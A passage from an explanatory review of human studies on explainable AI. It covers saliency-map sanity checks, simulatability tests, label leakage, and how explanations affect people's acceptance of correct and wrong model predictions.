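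The evidence is weaker here than for COVAR, because the "I don't know" button allows another interpretation. Suppose people choose an expression 40 percent of the time with one method and 80 percent with another, and one choice in five is wrong in both cases. On the model's errors, the follow rate would double from 8 to 16 percent if "I don't know" counts as disagreement, and the correction rate would double from 32 to 64 percent. People would look more biased towards the model only because they chose an expression more often. With two expressions to choose from, anyone who misreads the face gives the model's wrong answer, even without being influenced by the model.

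### Transparency or a clearer picture?

Workers in the film study could read the whole review with or without highlights, but participants in the face study could see only the highlighted pixels. A method could therefore do well by showing the pixels that make a face recognisable, such as the outline of a mouth, whether or not EmoPy used them.

EmoPy's low accuracy suggests that participants recognised the faces themselves. Someone who copied its predictions would have been right only about 60 percent of the time, so the predictions can't explain why people got every face right. On film reviews, by contrast, the model was more accurate than the workers, so they could improve by moving their answers towards its predictions.

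Research on guided backpropagation gives further reason for doubt. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model they are meant to explain. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers, including Google's Inception v3, with random numbers, starting from the output layer and moving towards the input. This destroys what the model has learned, so a method that explains the model should produce a very different picture. The pictures from the gradient method did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same throughout.

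In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new models on shuffled labels. These models could memorise their training data but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation's pictures did change visibly this time, but on a handwritten digit they still marked most of the digit as relevant, and a person could easily mistake the result for a sensible explanation. The researchers also found the pictures strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

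Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why. They began with a small convolutional network, which compares many filters with each small patch of an image, and gave it random weights. The steps are roughly these:

1. For each patch, the ordinary ReLU keeps only the filters that respond positively. Individually these filters are random, but their average resembles the patch itself.
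2. Guided backpropagation also discards the negative values coming back from the output. The remaining filters then add up, where otherwise positive and negative ones would cancel out and leave noise.
3. Putting the averages for all of the patches together gives back approximately the original image, whichever class the method is supposed to explain.

Training the network only partly changes this. In VGG-16, a trained image classifier, Nie and colleagues found that the learned filters remove some patches, such as areas without edges. Guided backpropagation therefore recovers only part of the image and depends somewhat on the early layers, but the choice of class still barely affects it. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient picture changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation picture hardly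 changed.

LRP has a similar weakness. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight methods that modify the backward pass, including LRP and guided backpropagation. For all of them except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers, which are closest to the decision. Plain gradient therefore has the best evidence of depending on the model among the three methods in the face study, but it came last with human participants.

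Later work has questioned the randomization test without overturning the main concern. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that confounding factors can affect the original comparison, and describes tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well in a modified test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that similarity scores can stay deceptively high after randomization because some of the input's structure survives in a network with random weights. If so, a method could fail the test even though it reflects something about the model. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partly defends such methods, describing their explanations as reliable in tests that cover up parts of the input but accepting that they are insensitive to random parameters. *Local Additive Feature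 Attribution* (2026) still treats the randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient for calling a method an explanation.

None of these results comes from EmoPy, so they don't prove that guided backpropagation ignored the model in the face study. The researchers could have settled the question by adding a condition in which they gave EmoPy random weights, ran guided backpropagation again and showed participants the resulting pixels. If people recognised the expressions just as well, the advantage would have nothing to do with what EmoPy had learned. Pixels from an edge detector would serve the same purpose.

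Memory also complicates the results, because every participant saw each of the ten photographs under all three methods, and each sequence ended with 60 percent of the pixels visible. By the second sequence for a given face, the participant had already seen it clearly and might recognise it from a few pixels. Random ordering spreads this advantage across the methods, so memory probably didn't create the ranking by itself. But accuracy at low visibility still partly reflects earlier trials, and a method that preserves outlines may make a previously seen face easier to recognise. Showing each participant a given face under only one method would have avoided this problem.

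### The case for testing explanations with people

Biessmann and Refiano ran the face study mainly to compare human results with an automated score. For the automated score, they gave EmoPy the same partly hidden photographs and measured how often it named the correct expression. The idea is that if a method has chosen the pixels that matter, the model should still do well with only those pixels.

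The two evaluations gave different results. At most levels of visibility, people did best with guided backpropagation and worst with gradient. No method was clearly best when measured by EmoPy's accuracy, and gradient came first in some conditions. The researchers also ranked the methods for each photograph, once by average human accuracy and once by the model's loss (a measure of how far its output was from the correct answer), and the two rankings did not match.

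Biessmann and Refiano argue from this that researchers should evaluate interpretability in its "natural habitat", where people use the explanations. In their view, being interpretable means being interpretable to someone. People who intuitively understand an explanation should make fast and accurate decisions with it, and both speed and accuracy are easy to measure. An automated score can't show whether an explanation helps a person, and in their experiment it didn't predict which explanations would. Schmidt and Biessmann add that such a test is practical because it needs no trained participants and can run in the background while annotators do their ordinary work.

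This is a good argument for human testing when the goal is to help people. It is a weaker argument for using annotation accuracy to measure transparency, since a clearer picture can also help people decide quickly and accurately. The automated score had a similar limitation because it also used the true labels as its key. When EmoPy is wrong, a faithful explanation should keep the pixels that led to the wrong answer, but this score would penalise it for doing so. This matters a great deal because EmoPy was wrong about 40 percent of the time. Checking whether EmoPy repeated its original prediction would have been a fairer test of faithfulness. The difference in rankings is therefore between two measures of correct labelling, one for people and one for the model.

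The group became more cautious about the benefits of transparency after its later experiments. BHT, Biessmann's university in Berlin, says on its project page that explanations can often increase trust and improve collaboration, but have also led people to trust a system blindly or ignore its recommendations. It reports that task difficulty and personality traits such as risk aversion can alter the effect.

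### Two scores from two questionnaires

*Proto-lm*, from 2023, also reports both scores, but not for the same answers. Its system adds a layer to a language model. The layer classifies a text by comparing it with learned prototypes, each corresponding to a training example. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged 50 examples each from SST-2, which contains snippets of film reviews, and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The study used the most accurate versions of the system, with accuracies of 97.0 percent on SST-2 (built on BART-large) and 94.6 percent on QNLI (built on RoBERTa-large).

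| Explanation | Agreement with the model, SST-2 | Agreement with the model, QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random training examples | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| The five closest training examples | 90.0% | 92.0% |

Guided backpropagation, which won the comparison on faces, came last of the four real explanation methods on SST-2. Here workers could read the whole text, so a method could not succeed simply by making the input recognisable. (Integrated gradients, the method not yet described, adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.)

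The sample questionnaires for SST-2 asked different questions depending on the type of explanation. Workers who saw the closest training examples were asked what the model had decided. Workers who saw highlights from LIME, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation were asked to choose the sentiment that the review expressed and told to pay close attention to the highlighted words. The table presents both results as simulatability, but only the first group was asked to predict the model's decision. The 2.7-point difference between LIME and the training examples on SST-2 could therefore come from the different questions rather than the explanations.

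The training examples also came with their labels. In the sample questionnaire, all five examples are labeled "positive", right below the question of whether the model chose positive or negative, so a worker could answer from the labels without reading the review. The result for random examples suggests that some workers did something like this. They agreed with the model only 42.3 percent of the time. The model is right 97 percent of the time, so anyone who can judge the sentiment of a short review should agree with it far more often. Either the labels of the irrelevant examples must have misled the workers, or the workers were not reading carefully.

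The study measured annotation accuracy with another question, which asked workers for the sentiment of the review and offered the examples as help. *Proto-lm* reports that accuracy fell slightly when workers saw the model's output as well as the closest examples, and suggests that they copied the model's mistakes. That may be true, but 50 examples from SST-2 would contain only one or two mistakes to copy. The two scores come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't show how often workers followed the model's errors, whereas it does for the film reviews in Schmidt and Biessmann's study.

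## How can a study test whether people can predict the model?

Participants can score well on simulatability without learning anything about the model, because if the model is accurate, they can match most of its outputs just by labelling the items correctly. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal used a neural network that classified about 81 percent of film review excerpts correctly. On ordinary test items, someone who judged every review correctly would have predicted about 81 percent of the network's outputs.

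A comparison group without explanations solves only part of this problem. An explanation may help people solve the task, as method B did in the 100-item example, and that alone raises their agreement with an accurate model.

Label leakage raises the score in another way. Suppose a method highlights the first word of a review whenever the model predicts "positive" and the last word whenever it predicts "negative". Participants who notice the pattern can predict every output, including the errors, without understanding how the model works. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, an explanation that encodes only the prediction. Real explanations can leak too. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME's output includes a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the answer.

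A comparison group doesn't help with leakage, because only the people who see the explanations benefit from it. Testing people on the model's errors doesn't help either, since a leak reveals wrong predictions as easily as right ones. (Some automated tests, covered later, try to adjust for leakage afterwards.)

### Hase and Bansal's design

Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 study to deal with both problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with the film review excerpts, and others with records of individuals, which a small neural network used to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The network was right about 83 percent of the time.

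The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The result is the change in participants' accuracy between the second and fourth phases, where an answer is correct if it matches the model's prediction. The test inputs had no explanations next to them, so an explanation could not give away the answer. Participants had to learn something general from the explained examples and apply it to new ones.

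Hase and Bansal also balanced the test inputs between the model's right and wrong predictions, so a participant who always gave the true label would score only 50 percent. Participants knew about this balance and had to answer every item.

In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction. They then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and later with one. They could see the explanation while they answered, but it explained the original prediction, which they already knew. The edit changed the model's prediction half the time, so repeating the original prediction would score 50 percent.

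One of the excerpts read, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The model classified it as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the two words LIME weighted most positively. A participant could infer from this that the prediction would probably stay positive. People who saw LIME or prototype explanations gave five correct answers out of six, up from three of six before.

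In another item, changing "bittersweet" to "teary" changed the model's prediction from positive to negative. The explanation from a method called Anchor was a rule whose only condition was that the word "bittersweet" was present. This rule didn't help with the edited sentence, which no longer contained the word.

### Did the explanations help?

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed words or features with their weights. Anchor gave a short rule, and the model is very likely to make the same prediction whenever that rule applies. The prototype method showed a similar example, and the decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction. A composite explanation combined all four.

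The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of the 95 percent confidence interval. Each column for a type of data combines both tests, and each column for a test combines both types of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
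| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Before they saw explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7 percent of the outputs for film reviews and 70.7 percent for income records. After they saw explanations, their accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in only two comparisons: LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, we should expect about one such result by chance.

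These results are often too imprecise to show that a method failed. LIME may have raised accuracy on film reviews by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 9. The study's 2,166 responses came from only 39 test sessions spread over ten combinations of method and data, some with as few as three sessions.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings were of little use for judging whether people could predict the model. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, an increase in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. LIME received the highest average rating on both kinds of data, although its measured benefit on film reviews was only one point.

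Participants in Hase and Bansal's study always predicted without explanations first, and then predicted the same items again. Colin and colleagues object that people may improve simply through practice, which would make the explanations look better than they were. Hase and Bansal could not measure this effect because they had no group that studied the examples twice without explanations. Some participants also said they found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time they reached the test, and forgetting would make the explanations look worse than they were.

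### Should people see the explanation during the test?

Earlier studies often left the explanation visible. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) asked crowd workers to guess what a small neural network had predicted for a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words. The network classified film reviews as positive or negative and newsgroup posts as coming from a Christian or an atheist group. Instructions and practice questions made clear that the network could be wrong. Nguyen collected 8,100 judgements on the reviews and 7,200 on the posts, and scored them against the network's predictions.

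Nguyen used two controls, showing some workers randomly chosen highlights and reporting accuracy separately for the network's right and wrong predictions. The figures below average these results for texts with ten highlights. The real highlights come from word omission, which removes each word in turn and measures how much the predicted probability falls.

| Texts | Highlights | Network right | Network wrong |
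|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random | 57% | 47% |
| Film reviews | Word omission | 92% | 81% |
| Newsgroup posts | Random | 66% | 51% |
| Newsgroup posts | Word omission | 73% | 74% |

On newsgroup posts, real highlights added 7 points where the network was right and 23 points where it was wrong. The likely reason, according to Nguyen, is that people can rely on their own judgement when the network is right, so its errors are a better test of an explanation.

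Workers' accuracy depended on the quality of the highlights. In another experiment on film reviews, Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones, and accuracy fell from about 86 percent with no replacements to 65 percent with eight. But workers could do well by reading the ten words and answering with the sentiment those words suggested. The experiment therefore shows that they could recognise the prediction from the highlights, but it doesn't show whether they could predict what the network would do with a new review.

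Sometimes even recognition failed. For one negative review that the network had classified as positive, the highlights included "quentin" and "clint". The network had learned to associate these names with good reviews, but most workers guessed wrong because they couldn't tell that from the names.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue against Hase and Bansal's practice of hiding explanations during the test. They say that people can't learn a complicated model from a few examples and so fall back on what they already believe. They add that hiding the explanations makes the test different from the training. They instead kept the explanations visible and tested people on a model whose behaviour nobody would expect.

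Their participants read a question and a short passage from Wikipedia, then selected the words they thought the model would give as its answer. After each item they saw the model's actual answer. Both models in the study were versions of BERT. One was trained to answer such questions, and the other was trained to return the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the second model would answer "recorded".

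The study had 123 participants, with different people in each condition. The researchers scored the same answers against both keys:

| Model | Highlights | Match with model | Match with correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 45% | 46% |
| Normal | Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Normal | Plain gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Last-word rule | None | 16% | 48% |
| Last-word rule | Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
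| Last-word rule | Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |

Without highlights, people kept predicting the correct answer even after repeatedly seeing the second model give a different one, but with highlights, many learned to expect its strange answers. Integrated gradients ranked first for the normal model and plain gradients ranked first for the model with the last-word rule, so testing only the normal model would have led to the wrong choice of method for the other.

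The benefit of the highlights is harder to judge. Participants without them found the correct answer less than half the time, which is low for factual questions about a short passage, so some may not have tried hard. The highlights may also have leaked the model's answer. González and colleagues limited them to the ten highest-scoring words for the start of the answer and ten for the end, but if the model's answer was among these, participants had only a few words to choose from. Plain gradients may have done best on the last-word rule because they marked the answer more clearly.

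### Training people on a biased model

Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during the test but tried to make the learning easier. They ran three image tasks on Mechanical Turk, with about 240 people per task. Each participant completed three rounds and never saw the true labels. In each round, they studied five training images, which showed the model's prediction with or without a highlight map, and were tested on seven new images without maps. They could look back at the training images during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory. Each person saw only one condition, which removed the practice effect.

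In the first task, an image classifier called InceptionV1 distinguished huskies from wolves. The researchers had deliberately trained it on biased photographs, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The model was wrong on half of the images that participants saw, so recognising the animals did not help them predict its answers.

Without maps, participants correctly predicted about 62 percent of the outputs, averaged over the three rounds. With Grad-CAM, a method that marks broad regions of an image, they correctly predicted about 82 percent. Two other methods also improved accuracy significantly. A map of visually striking areas unrelated to the classifier gave no benefit (59 percent), so highlighting alone was not enough.

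Highlights also helped on the second task, in which a model told apart two families of plants by their leaves. Few participants could have known the difference beforehand. Participants averaged 85 percent with simple gradient maps, the best method on this task, and 75 percent without maps. Gradient maps had been among the worst methods for the biased classifier.

In the third task, the model ResNet50 had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and the researchers again showed equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Participants without maps scored 60 percent, and no group with maps did significantly better. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show which part of an image influenced the model but not which features it detected there. Knowing that the biased classifier relies on snow is enough to predict its answers, but a highlighted ear doesn't show which ear shape the model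 associates with which fox.

### Changing the output instead of predicting it

A person may learn part of how a model works but still be unable to combine all the evidence in a new text to predict the model's output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore gave participants a second task. After guessing whether a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake, participants edited the review to make the model less confident in its prediction. They had three minutes and could watch the confidence change as they typed, but their edits had to preserve the guest's opinion of the hotel. This editing task is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation.

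The 173 participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews to reduce forgetting. Highlights appeared only in training, after the participant had guessed. The two models were a logistic regression, which was 87.8 percent accurate, and BERT, which was 89.8 percent accurate. People are right only about 60 percent of the time on this task, so their own knowledge could do little to help them match either model.

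None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. Participants without explanations guessed 57.1 percent of BERT's outputs correctly, and the estimated effect of LIME was zero, with a 95 percent interval from −5.5 to +5.4 points. Even showing people the weights of the logistic regression, a model many researchers consider easy to interpret, raised accuracy by only an estimated 2.3 points (−2.1 to +6.7).

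The editing task did show a difference. The most successful explanation came from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. Participants saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights and the 20 words that pointed most strongly towards each class. In the test, without this help, their edits reversed BERT's prediction on 31.6 percent of reviews, compared with 12.4 percent for people who had never seen explanations. The estimated effect was 18.7 points (10.8 to 26.6). Yet the same participants were no better at guessing BERT's output, with an estimated effect of −1.7 points (−6.9 to +3.6).

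People can score low on simulatability and still have learned something about the model. These participants had learned some words that moved the model's output, so they could change a prediction but not work out what it would be. LIME and integrated gradients didn't improve test performance on either task.

### What if the explanation is partly wrong?

None of these studies controlled how accurately an explanation described the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled this with an artificial task in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B. Each line contained a short stretch with an added peak (Class A) or valley (Class B), among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly determined the AI's decision.

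The classes meant nothing outside the experiment, so participants had no prior knowledge to use. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, but the position it marked could not reveal the answer because the researchers placed the peaks and valleys at random. Participants still had to look at the marked part of the line and know what to look for.

Baer and colleagues used a simulated AI rather than a trained model. It always gave the true class, and its decisions were the answer key, so simulatability and annotation accuracy were identical. This was a test of prediction because participants could learn the classes only from the AI's decisions, which they saw after each of 20 training items. They then predicted its decisions on 20 more items without feedback.

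Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness. At 100 percent, the heatmap covered the right stretch, apart from some added noise. At the lower levels, the researchers moved it sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of that stretch.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Difference from 100% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | |
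| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to +1.7) |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 points (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 points (−24.0 to −9.0) |

Guessing gives 50 percent, so people at the two lowest levels had learned very little. The difference between 70 and 55 percent correctness was small, and the results ruled out a drop of 10 points or more. They did not settle whether 85 percent correctness was worse than 100. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the results also don't show how much better a correct heatmap is than none.

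Even with fully correct heatmaps, many participants predicted the model at close to chance, while others did very well. Ratings were again a poor guide. At 55 percent correctness, 37 percent of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the AI's decisions. Only 12 of those 23 described the peaks and valleys. Nine described something else, such as a trend in the line, and two reported no pattern.

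Some of the nine may have used the right pattern without being able to put it into words, and the researchers had to classify short and sometimes vague replies. But good predictions don't have to come from the right theory. In Arora and colleagues' study, a linear model agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of a large set of hotel reviews, although it only adds up word weights and BERT works very differently. A person who had memorised those weights could predict BERT far better than any group in the experiment did.

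The same could happen with the classifier that relied on snow. If most snowy photographs also contained bare trees, a participant who believed the trees mattered would predict its outputs well. A photograph of a snowy field without trees would expose the mistake, because the two theories lead to different predictions. Researchers can include such cases in counterfactual tests, but only for the wrong theories they think of in advance.

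## When does better annotation show that an explanation helped?

If people label film reviews more accurately with highlights than without them, the highlights were useful. But the people may have learned nothing about the model, because highlights can lead to more correct labels by at least four routes:

- *Directing attention.* Marking "walked out" in the review from the start would help a hurried reader, whether or not the classifier had used those words.
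- *Revealing the prediction.* "Brilliant", "beautiful" and "wonderful" suggest that the classifier chose "positive". If the classifier is usually right, a reader who goes along with it will usually be right too.
- *Teaching the task.* After enough marked examples, the reader knows what to look for and can label new items better without help.
- *Exposing errors.* The reader notices that the classifier relied on three words of praise and ignored the walkout, concludes that its prediction is wrong and answers "negative".

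Of the ways an explanation can affect annotation, only exposing errors requires the reader to judge the model. The same three words can lead one reader to repeat the classifier's mistake and another to correct it. Overall annotation accuracy mixes these effects, so separating them takes several comparisons.

| Comparison condition | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| No highlights | Do the highlights help at all, by any route? |
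| Random highlights | Does the choice of words matter, or would any marks have the same effect? |
| Highlights chosen by people | Is pointing to good evidence enough, with no model involved? |
| The prediction alone | Does the explanation add anything to knowing the model's answer? |
| A later test without assistance | Did people learn the task? |

To find out whether an explanation exposes errors, researchers also need to look separately at the cases the model got wrong. People should correct a larger share of these errors when they see the prediction and explanation than when they see only the prediction. Schmidt and Biessmann included a check with random highlights, but none of the studies below has all five conditions.

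### Highlights with no model behind them

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested highlights chosen by people. Crowd workers first classified texts and marked the passages that supported their answers. Two researchers graded how much each passage would help someone reach the right answer. New workers then classified the texts with these passages highlighted. The highlights didn't explain any model's prediction, so any benefit had to come from the evidence itself.

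The three tasks were to decide whether a scientific abstract described a study of older adults, whether an abstract described technology for online social interaction, and whether an Amazon review was about a book. Four groups of workers saw useful highlights on 0, 33, 66 or 100 percent of the texts and unhelpful highlights on the rest. A fifth group saw several people's highlights combined, and a sixth saw text without highlights. In all, 1,337 workers gave 14,085 answers.

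| Task | Median accuracy, plain text | Median accuracy, all highlights useful |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 67% | 78% |
| Social technology | 67% | 67% |
| Book reviews | 94% | 94% |

The six groups did not differ significantly on the first task (p = 0.51), despite the 11-point difference. Useful highlights didn't significantly improve accuracy over plain text on any task. Poor highlights could reduce accuracy. On the Amazon reviews, the group that saw useful highlights on only a third of the texts did worse than every other group.

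The clear benefit was speed. On the Amazon reviews, useful highlights cut the median decision time from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds. In a second experiment, which put six long abstracts on each page, highlights that were mostly useful cut it from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds without changing median accuracy. More workers gave up at the start when the text had no highlights, so the groups may have differed in commitment. Faster work at the same accuracy would count as an improvement under Schmidt and Biessmann's information transfer rate, although here there was no model to understand.

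Workers who saw only unhelpful highlights were faster than those who saw a mixture with one third useful. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the first group learned to ignore the highlights. Random highlights may do less harm than occasional bad ones, so a control that uses them won't show how much harm an unreliable explanation can do.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) summarises a Carnegie Mellon University study that gives a more direct example of highlights that help without explaining the model. The study was based on matching submitted papers with suitable reviewers. In a simplified version of the task, participants looked for the article that best matched a summary. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse than when they saw only the model's scores.

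The researchers also designed highlights for the task, which marked similar phrases and sentences in the two documents. People made better decisions with these highlights than with the scores alone or the model explanations. In one example, a phrase about rising river levels distinguished the right article from the others. The new method marked it visibly, but SHAP, a widely used explanation method, did not. Chen and Talwalkar stress that their method doesn't explain the model, yet it would have ranked first in a study that used annotation accuracy to measure transparency.

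### What does an explanation add to the prediction?

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their model, a linear support vector machine, classified 87 percent of the test reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 participants from Mechanical Turk, who judged 20 reviews each.

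Some participants saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted, but not the model's prediction. The highlights didn't show which class each word supported, so they didn't directly reveal the label. Their accuracy was slightly but significantly higher than the 51.1 percent that people reached with plain reviews.

Even this small gain may have come from the training participants received before the test. They judged three reviews and saw the correct answers. One was fake and had the word "my" highlighted many times, and a participant later reported looking for "My's" and "I's". Lai and Tan say the improvement might not have happened without the training reviews.

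Showing the prediction made a much larger difference:

| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlights | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding highlights to the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points, but adding a single sentence about the model's accuracy raised it by 12.7. Even a false statement that the model was only 50 percent accurate made people significantly more accurate than no statement. It seems to have encouraged them to follow the model, when it should have discouraged them. The gain from highlights therefore may not show that they helped people judge the model.

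The highlights probably worked in a similar way. Participants accepted 78.7 percent of the predictions when they saw real highlights and 73.4 percent when they saw random ones. Both rates were significantly higher than when participants saw only the prediction. So it mattered which words were highlighted, but part of the effect came from having any highlights at all.

The formula for the follow rate makes it possible to estimate what happened on the model's errors. With 78.7 percent acceptance, 72.5 percent accuracy and a model that is right 87 percent of the time,

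f = ½ + (0.787 − 0.725) / (2 × 0.13) ≈ 0.74

The same figures give an acceptance rate of about 79 percent for the model's correct predictions. People who saw real highlights therefore accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones, and Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two rates in this condition. If the highlights had exposed many errors, people should have accepted wrong predictions much less often than correct ones.

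### Why an accurate model makes persuasion look helpful

As on Schmidt and Biessmann's film reviews, moving people's answers towards those of a more accurate model tends to raise their accuracy. For two classes, the change in annotation accuracy is

m·Δr − (1 − m)·Δf

where r is the share of correct predictions that people accept. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept every prediction, right or wrong. If the model is 87 percent accurate, their accuracy rises by 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points. If the model is 60 percent accurate, it rises by only 2 points, and at 50 percent it doesn't change. The explanation is equally persuasive in all three cases and never helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

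*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight sets of published results in which people did better with AI assistance and explanations, on tasks from predicting loan defaults to answering trivia questions. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the people using it.

Bansal and colleagues then tested explanations with 1,626 people on tasks where the AI was about as accurate as they were. The tasks were judging the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answering logic questions from the law school admission test. In every condition with AI assistance, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's prediction with its confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the net change was small.

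Highlighting evidence for both classes may reduce this problem. In a pilot study, 150 crowd workers judged beer reviews with help from a logistic regression. Some saw highlights only for the predicted class, while others saw highlights for both classes in different colours. People who saw both were less likely to follow wrong predictions, probably because the highlights encouraged them to consider the alternative, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. The main study also tried highlighting both classes only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve on the other explanations.

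These experiments used models from before 2021, but explanations didn't help people override wrong advice from the newer AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* either.

### Three species of bee

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, combined a prediction-only control with a later test without assistance. They recruited 1,200 people on the crowdsourcing site Toloka to identify three easily confused species of wild bee from photographs. The model was ResNet50, an image classifier. Each person worked through three tasks of ten images:

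1. They classified the images without help.
2. They classified new images with help from the model.
3. They classified more new images without help.

Half of the images in each task were easy for the model and half were hard, meaning the model gave the correct species a probability below 80 percent.

The six groups of 200 differed only in the help they received in the second task. One group saw the model's prediction, and another saw the prediction with the model's confidence. The other four saw the prediction, the confidence and an explanation. Two of the explanation methods, CoProNN and TCAV, showed image patches that represented visual concepts and marked each one as relevant or irrelevant. The other two, Gradient Similarity and Representer Point Selection, showed the three most similar training photographs that the model classified the same way.

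Assistance raised accuracy in all six groups, but explanations added no significant gain over the prediction alone. The paper concludes that "explanations considerably improved user performance during collaboration", but this is true only in comparison with no assistance, and the two groups without explanations improved about as much.

Participants' answers matched the model's predictions 57.3 percent of the time without assistance and 71.9 percent with it. The groups differed more on images that the model got wrong:

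| Assistance in the second task | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 47.29% |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.31% |
| With concepts from CoProNN | 47.67% |
| With concepts from TCAV | 45.25% |
| With photographs from Gradient Similarity | 62.95% |
| With photographs from Representer Point Selection | 69.1% |

Everyone could see the prediction while answering, so these figures measure acceptance, not simulatability.

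The largest difference in the table, between 47.29 and 69.1 percent, overstates the photographs' effect. People who saw photographs also saw the model's confidence, so the fairer comparison is with the second group, at 52.31 percent, which still leaves a difference of almost 17 points. Three photographs of similar-looking bees are persuasive even when all three show the wrong species.

Participants who saw TCAV explanations agreed with wrong predictions least often, seven points less than the group that saw the prediction and confidence. This might mean that TCAV helped them notice some errors. But there were three species to choose from, so participants could reject a wrong prediction and still choose a wrong label. Only the correction rate on errors would show whether TCAV led to more correct labels on these images.

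In the third task, every group did about as well as it had in the first, so the help given in the second task had improved people's answers only while it was available. Ten assisted images may be too few to learn from, and Chiaburu and colleagues mention that people may have been tired by the end. They also excluded anyone with fewer than three correct answers in any task, which would remove some people who started badly and then learned.

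### Can an explanation teach the task?

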